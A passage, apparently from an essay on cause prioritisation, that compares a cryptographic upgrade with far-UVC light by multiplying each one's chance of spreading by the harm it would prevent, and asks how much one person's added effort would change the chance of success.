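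A better way to compare candidates is to multiply each one's chance of spreading by the harm it would prevent. Suppose a cryptographic upgrade would prevent 4 units of harm and has an 80% chance of spreading, while far-UVC light would prevent 100 units but has only a 5% chance. The expected benefit is 3.2 units for the upgrade and 5 for far-UVC. Far-UVC therefore ranks higher, even though no single decision could spread it and building owners would have to be persuaded over many years.

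Someone deciding where to work should also ask how much their effort would change the chance of success. Google plans to move the web's CAs off P-256 whether or not another campaigner joins in, so extra pressure there would achieve almost nothing. If a few years' work with building-standards bodies raised far-UVC's chance of success from 5% to 7%, that work would add 2 units of expected benefit.
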